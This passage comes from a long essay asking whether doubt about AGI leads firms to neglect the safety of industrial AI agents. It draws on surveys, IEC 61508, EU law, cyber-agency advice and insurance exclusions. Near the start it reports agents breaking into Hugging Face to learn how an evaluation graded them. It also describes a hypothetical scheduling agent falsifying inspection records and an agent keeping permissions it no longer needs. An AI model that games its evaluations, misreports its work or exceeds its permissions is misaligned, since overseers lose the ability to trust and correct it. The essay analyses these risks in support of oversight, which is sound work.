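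In the July keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," and named as one possible cause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a September note on Anthropic's measurements of how much of the company's work AI does, he wrote that people need not supervise every task as long as they can still step in at enough points in the process. He said a fully closed loop of self-improvement could destroy that balance, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. The 2025 essay had mentioned the loop only as a possibility.

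The September note came out after a series of incidents in which AI companies lost control of agents during tests. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which has more than 13,000 words and is their longest work on safety since the original essay. They presented their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. For at least these two doubters, evidence that agents can misbehave led to more attention to safety.

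### Does doubting AGI mean distrusting today's agents?

The prediction that doubters take more care assumes that they distrust present agents as well as future ones. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some reason to think the two attitudes are separate. The researchers used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI from interviews with experts and commentators on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each made up of an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The speakers differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and seldom disagreed about current facts.

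One pair was Yann LeCun, who doubts that today's kind of language model can reach human-level intelligence, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose comparison with climate denial appears in the previous section. They agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. If engineers are similar, an engineer's doubts about AGI reveal little about how often they expect a scheduling agent to fail this year, which is p in the spending model. Those doubts may reveal more about L, the loss from each failure, since an engineer who thinks people can always recover from mistakes will expect smaller losses. That weakens the case that doubters are more careful and gives the neglect argument some support, but only through L.

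The study measured stated beliefs, not safety practice. Some of the people in it who were optimistic about risk did not doubt AGI, and podcast guests have usually thought about the subject far more than plant managers have.

People's confidence in an AI tool does seem to be related to whether they check its work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 usable examples of real tasks, about three each. For each task, they rated on a five-point scale their confidence in the AI's ability to do it and in their own ability to do it without AI. They also reported whether they had thought critically, for example by setting a clear goal or checking the answer.

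The workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. The statistical model adjusted for task type, personal characteristics and multiple examples from the same worker.

The survey is unusual because it measured a belief and a practice in the same people, but the belief was about how well AI performs a particular task, not about AGI. The practice was self-reported, and almost 72% of the workers were under 35. Confidence may make people careless, but it could also be that people who never check stay confident because they never find the mistakes. Some may have been right to check less because the AI was good at the task. The finding suggests that asking the pump plant's planners how well they think the agents schedule would probably reveal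 more about who checks what than asking the chief engineer when AGI will arrive.

### Checking the answer and watching the agent

A doubter who checks every schedule may still miss harm in how the agent produced it. The 319 workers in Lee and colleagues' study mostly described checking the quality of answers. Of these workers, 125 compared the AI's output with objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 compared it with outside sources. But the pump plant's agent might meet every delivery date by marking a machine inspection as complete when nobody has done it, and a planner who reads only the finished schedule would think the work was excellent.

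A doubter can reply that some precautions against poor work also prevent harmful actions. An engineer who expects an AI agent to produce bad schedules may deny it permission to edit inspection records, which also prevents it from falsifying them. Proofreading the agent's output does not provide this protection. The argument that doubters are more careful is therefore stronger for firms that respond to distrust by restricting the agent's access than for firms that respond by rereading its output.

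It also matters whether a firm's staff can act on what they notice. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), effective oversight of agents requires people to know what a system can and cannot do, see its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. A night-shift planner with an off switch but no log of the agent's actions can stop the agent but can't see what it has done. If the plant makes that planner responsible for the agents, it has someone to blame for a failure but has done little to prevent one.

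### What happens after months of good work

A doubter's caution may not last, because people tend to check a machine less as they come to trust it, a tendency called automation complacency. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while also catching any malfunctions that an automated monitoring system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching its failures. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught the failures efficiently in both conditions.

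*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental research and concludes that complacency arises when other work competes for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. The review reaches a similar conclusion about automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

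At the pump plant, the chief engineer may doubt the agents on principle, but it is the planners who check the agents' work, between phone calls and rush orders. Telling them to be sceptical would probably not be enough. The 1993 result also suggests that supervisors stay alert when an agent has frequent, visible faults and become complacent when it works steadily for months, so complacency may get worse as agents improve.

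Some reduction in checking is reasonable, because a good record is evidence. Suppose the agents make 40 schedule changes a day and a planner reviews all 5,000 changes made over 125 working days without finding a fault. A standard statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of changes reviewed, or 0.06%. But at 10,000 changes a year, that still allows up to six faulty changes, and one of them could stop a production line. The calculation also assumes that the planner would have noticed any fault and that future changes will resemble past ones. A new version of the model or wider permissions would break the second assumption.

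Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control of AI by giving it more authority only as it proves reliable. But people also watch an agent less closely as its record improves, so someone has to keep checking it even when checking seems least necessary.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is worse with agents, because current designs make supervision difficult and long use of AI wears away the skills that supervision requires. Companies tell users to check the results for mistakes but give them almost no tools for doing so. The position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how quickly a factory's planners would lose their skills. Its argument is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that people who are confident in their own ability report more critical thinking. A planner who has not built a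 schedule by hand for two years may have lost both the confidence and the ability to spot a bad one.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and organisations that use agents to support human judgement and counteract the loss of skill. The pump plant could have planners make the schedule themselves one day a month, and slip a few deliberate errors into the agents' output to see who catches them. It could also rely more on protections that don't need anyone's attention. A circuit breaker works as well on the four-hundredth day as on the first, as long as nobody has raised its limit. A doubter who installs such protections at the start may leave the plant safer for years, even after the doubt has worn off.

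### Why believers might hurry

Expecting AGI soon can make people feel they have to hurry. In the July keynote, Narayanan described people in Silicon Valley who think AI will replace their work within a few years and have decided to build wealth as fast as they can before their skills lose value. Executives might reason similarly about their firms and assume that any manufacturer without agents by next year will never catch up.

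The cost of delay fits into a variant of the earlier spending model. Suppose that without any testing the pump plant would lose $1 million to agent failures in the first year, and that each month of testing before release cuts the remaining loss by about 39%. Let V be the savings the plant gives up for each month it waits. The total cost of testing for t months is

1,000,000·e^(−0.5t) + V·t

and the best testing period is

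t = 2·ln(500,000/V)

If waiting costs $50,000 a month, the plant should test for about 4.6 months. A believer who puts the cost at $150,000 would stop after 2.4 months. If the true cost is $50,000, stopping early raises the total cost from about $330,000 to $420,000. But if the believer is right, 2.4 months is correct, and testing for 4.6 would cost about $130,000 more. Hurrying is underinvestment only when the believer overestimates the cost of waiting or underestimates the danger.

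A belief in AGI may also affect how a firm designs its work. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) criticises Silicon Valley's dominant view of AI, in which AGI means machines that can do, without help, everything a person can. A plant manager who shares that vision might plan for a scheduling office with no staff and regard each approval step as a temporary nuisance. One who expects people and AI to continue working together has more reason to keep the planners and give them good tools. The paper is about the direction of AI research, so extending its argument to factory managers is a guess.

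Some doubters accuse the AI companies themselves of recklessness. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport (2026), for example, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He still thinks the attempt can cause harm. However, he is criticizing the frontier labs, and an industrial firm that rents a model, such as a pump maker, is not trying to build superintelligence.

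Belief in AGI may also lead people to slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier" out of concern that safety work is falling behind AI's capabilities. An industrial executive with the same worry might order longer trials. A manager who thinks AGI is impossible may still rush to install agents for fear of being left behind by a rival that has used them to cut its delivery times.

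None of this evidence measures how long firms that expect AGI and firms that doubt it test their agents before release. The same expectation of rapid progress could lead an executive to order a larger monitoring system and to switch the agents on before that system is working.

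## The case that law, standards and insurance outweigh belief

Doubt about AGI may make an engineer careless or careful, but this matters only if the engineer is free to decide what to spend on safety. A regulator, a customer or an insurer may already have set much of the pump plant's safety budget, whatever the chief engineer believes about AGI.

In the spending model, an outside requirement sets a minimum for safety spending. The engineer who puts the yearly chance of an agent failure at 0.5% wants to spend $92,000 a year, and one who correctly puts it at 2% wants to spend $230,000. If the law requires controls that cost $250,000, both spend $250,000 and their disagreement doesn't affect spending. If it requires only $50,000 of controls, both spend what they would have spent anyway. Law, standards and insurance therefore outweigh belief only where they require more than someone who doubts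 the risk would choose, and where they apply to the agents the firm runs. The texts of laws, standards and insurance policies can show how far such rules exist, but not what managers believe or what firms spend.

### Functional safety on one machine

Functional safety is the oldest of these outside requirements. Engineers in many industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or narrower standards derived from it. They start with a machine and a way it could hurt someone.

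At the pump plant, a test stand fills each finished casing with water and raises the pressure to check for leaks. A technician used to type in the test pressure, but now an agent reads it from the order and sends it to the stand. If the agent reads the wrong order, it may set 60 bar for a casing built for 20, and the casing may burst beside a worker.

In the hazard analysis, the engineers estimate how often the pressure would become dangerous without any protection. Suppose they expect this once in five years and give each burst a one-in-ten chance of killing someone. That makes one death every 50 years. If the firm will tolerate no more than one death in 20,000 years, it needs a protective function that fails at most once in every 400 times the stand needs it. IEC 61508 sorts these requirements into four safety integrity levels. The test stand needs level 2, which covers failure rates between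 one in 100 and one in 1,000. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

The protective function works without the agent. A second pressure sensor feeds a separate safety controller, which opens a valve and releases the water if the pressure passes the limit. Each casing size has its own clamp, and the limit comes from the clamp, not from the order the agent reads. A spring opens the valve if the power fails. Even if the agent misreads every order or an intruder takes control of it, the valve will still open as long as neither can write to the safety controller. Technicians test the whole chain at set intervals because a valve stuck shut would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

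The calculation includes an estimate of how often the agent will send a bad pressure value, so an engineer's trust in the agent can affect the result, even though beliefs about AGI are not an input. The standard's 2010 edition limits this effect by barring engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years of continuous running.

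| Expected dangerous pressures, with no protection | Expected deaths, with no protection | Failures allowed in the protective function | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 11 years (the lowest rate allowed) | One in 114 years | 1 in 175 | 2 |
| Once in 5 years | One in 50 years | 1 in 400 | 2 |
| Once a year | One in 10 years | 1 in 2,000 | 3 |

An engineer's beliefs about the agent can raise the level of protection required here but can't lower it below level 2. An engineer who thinks the agent never makes mistakes still has to install level 2 protection, while one who distrusts it may have to install level 3.

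Standards bodies are extending the method to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, as on the test stand. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new work keeps the scope of the 2024 report and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

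The valve protects the worker, but it doesn't stop the agent from testing a pump at too low a pressure. If the agent sets 5 bar instead of 20, a leaking pump can pass and go to a customer. Functional safety covers that mistake only if the leak could injure someone.

### What the cyber agencies advise for plants

Government advice on AI in operational technology covers more kinds of failure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies, appeared in December 2025. It gives owners of critical infrastructure four principles:

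- understand AI, including how it fails, and train staff so that they keep their manual skills;
- consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established tool would do the job;
- set up governance, with clear responsibilities and with tests away from live equipment;
- build in oversight and fail-safes.

The agencies hold that people remain responsible for functional safety. They tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. AI that only makes recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies note that large language models can make up plausible but false data, and say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

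The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to set thresholds for switching and to add AI failures to their emergency plans. An agent that controls the test stand would need a threshold at which the technician takes over again, and the technician would still need to know how to run a test manually.

The monitoring advice is specific enough for an auditor to check. The agencies advise operators to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody mistakes its actions for a person's. They also advise operators to define the limits of safe behaviour and look for departures from them. The agencies prefer pushing data out of the plant's control network to giving AI a standing connection into it.

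The pump plant's customers could write some of this into their contracts. The agencies advise operators to require suppliers of control equipment to disclose any AI features, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off under agreed conditions. A waterworks that buys pumps with built-in controllers could ask for these terms regardless of what the pump maker's chief engineer thinks about AI.

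None of the advice depends on a forecast of AGI. The agencies justify it by citing the risks of model drift, false alarms, poor data and staff losing their skills. People who doubt AGI is coming can accept all of these reasons. The acknowledgements include the oil company BP and several security firms, so some of the advice comes from people who run or protect industrial plants. But CISA and its partners state that all actions under the document are voluntary, so a firm that ignores it breaks no rule unless a contract or another law makes the advice binding.

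The May 2026 guidance on AI agents applies beyond the plant floor. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance on AI agents from the "Five Eyes" countries. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber agency, notes that it covers risks from the agents' own behaviour as well as threats to them. The risks TechNation lists include privilege creep, in which an agent gradually gains more permissions than its task needs, and event records that are hard to follow. Both could arise with the scheduling agents. For example, if a planner gives an agent access to the maintenance plan during a busy week and nobody withdraws it, the agent could postpone an inspection six months later.

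### European duties and their dates

European law is binding, but many of its requirements for industrial AI do not apply yet. The AI Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, cover "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

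| Industrial use | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| New machinery, with or without AI | Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements | January 2027 |
| AI as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that assigns work according to workers' behaviour or traits | AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
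| High-risk AI in machinery | High-risk requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |
| Scheduling or purchasing agents with no safety role | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | already in force |

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027, and APA Engineering urges manufacturers to plan for that deadline. The regulation already includes some rules that affect AI. For example, a control system that changes its own behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning to change their behaviour.

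The 2026 regulation takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must carry over requirements such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but it is not required to include the AI Act's article on firms that use high-risk systems, which covers matters such as assigning trained people to oversee them. Machine makers will therefore have most of the new duties, while a plant that buys a machine will rely mainly on the maker's instructions and general workplace safety law. A plant that substantially modifies a machine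 can take on the maker's duties, so adding an agent to an old test stand could bring the pump plant within the rules.

Much depends on the definition of "safety component". Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the regulation's introductory text, a system does not perform a safety function if its only purpose is, for instance, performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety.

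The scheduling agents would probably fall outside this definition, but an AI system that decided when to open the test stand's valve would fall inside it. The agent that sets the test pressure is harder to classify, because its purpose is automation but its failure could burst a casing. The plant's lawyers could argue that the independent valve prevents the danger, so the agent's failure endangers nobody. If that argument succeeds, a good protective valve also reduces the plant's legal duty to monitor the agent.

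A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This gives an executive who sees the rules as a nuisance a reason to launch early and make few design changes afterward.

Almost every firm already has a duty to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI. This is also the lightest duty, and the European Union states that firms need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A chief engineer who thinks agents are ordinary software could plausibly comply with a short course.

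### Insurers and the cost of AI losses

Insurance could affect the office agents that safety law does not cover. Firms buy commercial general liability policies to pay for injury or damage they cause to others. Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI and so paid for losses it caused, an arrangement that coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now ending this arrangement, much as they excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies 20 years ago. In one of his examples, a badly calibrated vision system in a factory passes an entire defective run, which leads to thousands of claims instead of one.

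In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American liability insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Exclusion* (2025), written for policies that cover a firm's finished products, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses". A second form does the same for general liability policies and also removes cover for injuries such as libel. A third removes cover only for injuries such as libel.

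On these terms, the pump plant's insurance might not cover damage from the leaking pump. Suppose the agent tests the casing at 5 bar, the pump passes, and the pump later floods a customer's control room. If the agent runs on a language model, the insurer can argue that the damage arose out of generative AI. It is less clear whether the exclusion also applies to a vision system that only passes or rejects parts, since a court would have to decide whether a verdict on a part is a "response".

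Insurers have shown strong interest in the AI exclusion forms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed such requests in 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes an insurance lawyer who thinks insurers that filed the forms will probably go on to use them. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports that the broadest form has begun to appear on general liability policies and may leave gaps in cover for builders who use AI in estimating and scheduling. An approved filing allows an insurer to exclude AI losses but does not show how many of its policies do so.

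Exclusions have a mixed effect on the argument that insurance outweighs belief. Suppose that 80% of the pump plant's losses from agents are claims by customers. If a policy pays those claims and sets no conditions, the plant bears only a fifth of each loss and has less reason to prevent it. If the policy excludes AI, the plant bears the whole loss. A third kind of policy pays the claims but requires $230,000 worth of controls. The spending model gives these budgets:

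| Policy | Engineer believes p is 2% (correct) | Engineer believes p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 80% of losses, no conditions | $69,000 | $0 |
| Excludes AI | $230,000 | $92,000 |
| Pays 80% of losses, requires controls | $230,000 | $230,000 |

Excluding AI raises spending in both columns, but the plant still acts on its own engineer's estimate of the risk. Only the policy with conditions replaces that estimate with the insurer's, and the engineer would still have to choose to buy it. The engineer who believes p is 0.5% would turn it down, because he or she expects a total cost of about $192,000 without it and about $235,000 plus the premium with it. A customer could require the plant to have the policy, since, as CSIS notes, businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance.

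Policies with conditions exist, but they are a small part of the market. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before granting cover, and that the available specialist products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per firm. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a November 2026 product for smaller firms. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation at Lloyd's of London, includes both an absolute exclusion for AI risks and questions that insurers could ask applicants. However, CSIS concludes that for most American policies, insurers are regulating "by withdrawal" and do not tell customers which precautions would get them cover.

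The withdrawal is also far from complete. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may still be covered by conventional policies. The estimate comes from a company that insures agents and would gain if firms bought separate cover. If it is roughly right, many firms are still in the top row of the table, where insurance weakens the case for spending on safety. The insurance broker Marsh would prefer a more selective approach, and its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers exclude AI broadly (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

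### Agents outside the rules

The strictest rules apply where language-model agents are still uncommon. CISA and its partners report that plants typically use predictive models near the machinery, while language models usually run on business networks. The pump plant's purchasing, scheduling and software agents would run on those business networks too.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders a cheaper grade of steel for three months because a supplier has changed its part numbers. Nobody gets hurt in the plant, so no safety function responds. Purchasing isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. Contract law may make the firm compensate its customers later, but it doesn't require the firm to log the agent's orders or have someone review them. The May 2026 guidance recommends such measures, but the chief engineer is free to ignore it. Beliefs about AI therefore have the most room to affect safety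 spending in cases like this, if they affect it at all.

Small differences in design can change which rules apply to an agent. An agent that assigns jobs to machines carries few legal duties, but one that uses past performance to decide which worker gets the night shift may count as high-risk from December 2027. An agent that suggests a test pressure to a technician raises fewer safety concerns than one that sends the pressure directly to the test stand. A firm that wants to avoid the rules can have its agent only make suggestions, then let the technician approve every one without looking.

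Compliance of that kind satisfies an auditor without making anyone safer. The plant can keep perfect logs that nobody reads, or record 200 approvals a day by a planner who has stopped checking them. Insurers would struggle to notice. CSIS says they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers have the controls they claim, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, likewise says that cyber insurers influence their customers' security but that market realities may limit this influence. Competition can also discourage inspection. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo, a company offering AI liability cover, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits".

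Belief could then affect how well a firm carries out a requirement, even if it doesn't affect whether the firm complies. Two plants might buy the same logging system to satisfy the same customer. In one, the chief engineer expects agents to fail in unfamiliar ways and has someone read the logs every morning. In the other, the engineer regards agents as ordinary software and opens the logs only when an auditor visits. The plants' budgets might differ by one part-time salary, and a survey of compliance would not show the difference.

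Researchers could separate the effects of rules and beliefs by comparing agents within the same firms. If outside requirements decide spending, doubters and believers should monitor their regulated agents about equally well, and any gap should appear in how they monitor purchasing and office agents. Researchers could also compare how firms monitor a high-risk system before the European deadline in December 2027 and a year after it. If doubters catch up with believers only after the deadline, and their beliefs have not changed, that would suggest the law changed their behaviour.

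## Whether people who doubt AGI also discount the risks of agents

Few rules cover the pump plant's purchasing and scheduling agents, so the people who run the plant decide how closely to watch them. If the neglect argument is right, anyone there who doubts AGI will also think that agents carry little risk. But if doubters are more careful than believers, they will rate the risk higher. Surveys can help decide between these predictions, although few measure the same people's beliefs about both AGI and agents.

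### What AI experts in industry think of safety work

The neglect argument's picture of people who see AI as ordinary software comes from Field's survey of AI experts, which covered AGI, catastrophe and safety work. The survey measured beliefs but not what anyone did at work. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students and some safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

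In the survey, AGI meant AI that does STEM research (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) better than the best human scientists, possibly with other advanced abilities. Software that could run the whole pump plant without staff would not count as AGI unless it could also do better research than the best scientists.

Field reports that 16.3% of respondents were in industry, which would be about 18 of the 111. However, the industry averages probably come from only 14 people. One of those averages is 2.93, which 18 whole-number answers cannot produce, but 14 can produce all the industry averages. The difference may be due to the 24 respondents who dropped out before the final third of the survey.

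Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Industry average | Academic average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
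| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The industry respondents leaned towards thinking catastrophic risks are overstated, more so than the academics. Yet they were the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. Their average response to that statement was 1.86, so at most four of the 14 can have agreed with it. According to the neglect argument, people who dismiss catastrophic risks should also dismiss precautions, but this group as a whole did not.

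The industry group has only 14 people. Given how widely answers varied across the whole survey, its averages could easily be off by 0.6 or 0.7 in either direction. The gaps between industry and academics could therefore all be due to chance, and even the industry group's lean towards "overstated" is uncertain. Its rejection of the claim that safety work wastes time is more certain, because its average of 1.86 is far below the neutral answer of 3.

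"Safety work" may also have meant different things to different respondents. A machine learning engineer might think of testing a model before release, while someone from a factory might think of guards and interlocks. Respondents could also approve of safety work easily, because they did not have to say how much delay or expense they would accept for it.

The survey also measures doubt imperfectly. The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgement, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 but worries about it anyway would have to disagree. The statement about existing methods tests doubt more directly, and the industry respondents mostly rejected it (2.29). On average, they doubted that today's methods lead to AGI, were about neutral on whether AGI is too distant to worry about, and valued safety work.

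A person can doubt AGI and still worry about present systems. One respondent wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people can certainly use AI where it doesn't belong, such as by putting a neural model in direct control of a vehicle. An engineer with these opinions would presumably object to letting an agent set the pressure on the pump plant's test stand.

### Tools, coworkers and the off switch

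Experts who thought that AI systems will be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Field found that the same people tended to want AGI sooner. The survey asked when AGI should be built and offered four answers, from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement that people can always turn AI off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

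People who want AGI soon presumably think it is possible, so someone can hold the tool view without doubting AGI. A plant manager could expect AGI by 2030, look forward to it, and still leave the agents unmonitored, believing that someone can always switch them off. The manager would then show the neglect that the argument predicts in people who doubt AGI, despite believing in it.

But Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it, and someone who wants it tomorrow may expect it in 50 years. Field describes the "too far away" statement as highly correlated with other beliefs, but leaves it out of the network that shows the strongest correlations. Doubters may therefore hold the tool view somewhat more often than believers do, though the survey does not show by how much.

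The industry respondents also seem to accept only half of the tool view. They leaned towards the idea that AI will have no goals of its own (3.50) but slightly against the idea that people can always turn it off (2.71). These answers are compatible, since an engineer may be sure that a scheduling agent has no goals and also know that switching it off would leave production lines without a schedule.

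In business surveys, "tool" has a different meaning. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. The researchers surveyed managers and staff for the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG in spring 2025, and analysed 2,102 responses from 116 countries. They describe tools as predictable and made for a fixed purpose, whereas agents plan, act and adapt. A manager can call an agent a coworker for this reason and still believe that it has no goals and can always be switched off.

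Many respondents were probably just choosing the better of two metaphors. When asked what roles AI already plays in their organisations, only 11% chose "colleague" and 26% chose "assistant".

Thinking of an agent as a coworker could make a firm more careful or less careful. New employees get training, a supervisor and a limit on what they can approve, and Vibhor Rastogi, an investor at Citi Ventures quoted by Ransbotham and colleagues, wants companies to train, coach and supervise agents in the same way. But people also stop checking the work of colleagues they trust, and give them more to do. In the survey, 10% of respondents said that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisations, and 35% expected this within three years. The share who said AI works independently of people was 14%, and respondents' answers put it at 39% by then.

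Even organisations that already use agents extensively invest more often in AI that advises people than in AI that acts alone. In that group, 79% were investing in AI that generates insights for a human decision-maker and 54% in AI that makes and carries out decisions. Of the survey figures cited here, only these come close to showing what firms do, and they cover investment in AI, not in safety. BCG, which earns money by advising companies on AI, sponsored the research and employs three of its five authors.

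### Whether knowing more about safety changes minds

Doubters may discount risks because they have never come across the arguments for them. Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms from AI safety research, and counted them as unfamiliar with a term if they had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among respondents, 33% were unfamiliar with the alignment problem (the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests) and 58% with scalable oversight (keeping control of systems more capable than the people checking them). And 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

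Scalable oversight is the most relevant of these concepts to an industrial firm, because a planner faces the same problem when checking a schedule too complicated to follow. Of the respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

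Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In addition, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. This suggests that many experts know little outside their own specialty, whatever they think of AI risk.

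A small experiment within the survey tested whether reading about the risks would change opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem;
- Bill Joy's essay warning about several new technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

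When respondents rated the same statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Giving engineers an article about superintelligence would therefore probably not improve a firm's monitoring. However, Field's experts had thought about AI for years, and managers who know less about it might be easier to persuade, as the German business representatives in the climate survey seemed to be.

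### Executives who expect AGI

Doubt about AGI may be less common among executives than the neglect argument assumes. In April 2025, PwC surveyed 308 US executives, a third in top management and just over half at director level. Of these, 71% agreed that agents are advancing so quickly that AGI will be a reality within two years. PwC described AGI as AI that can think, learn and solve problems as broadly and flexibly as a human. An executive could expect this kind of AGI and still doubt AGI as Field defines it, which must outperform the best scientists.

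The wording also encouraged people to agree, because it combined a remark about the speed of progress with a forecast. A director who had just watched an impressive demonstration might have said yes without thinking about the forecast's date.

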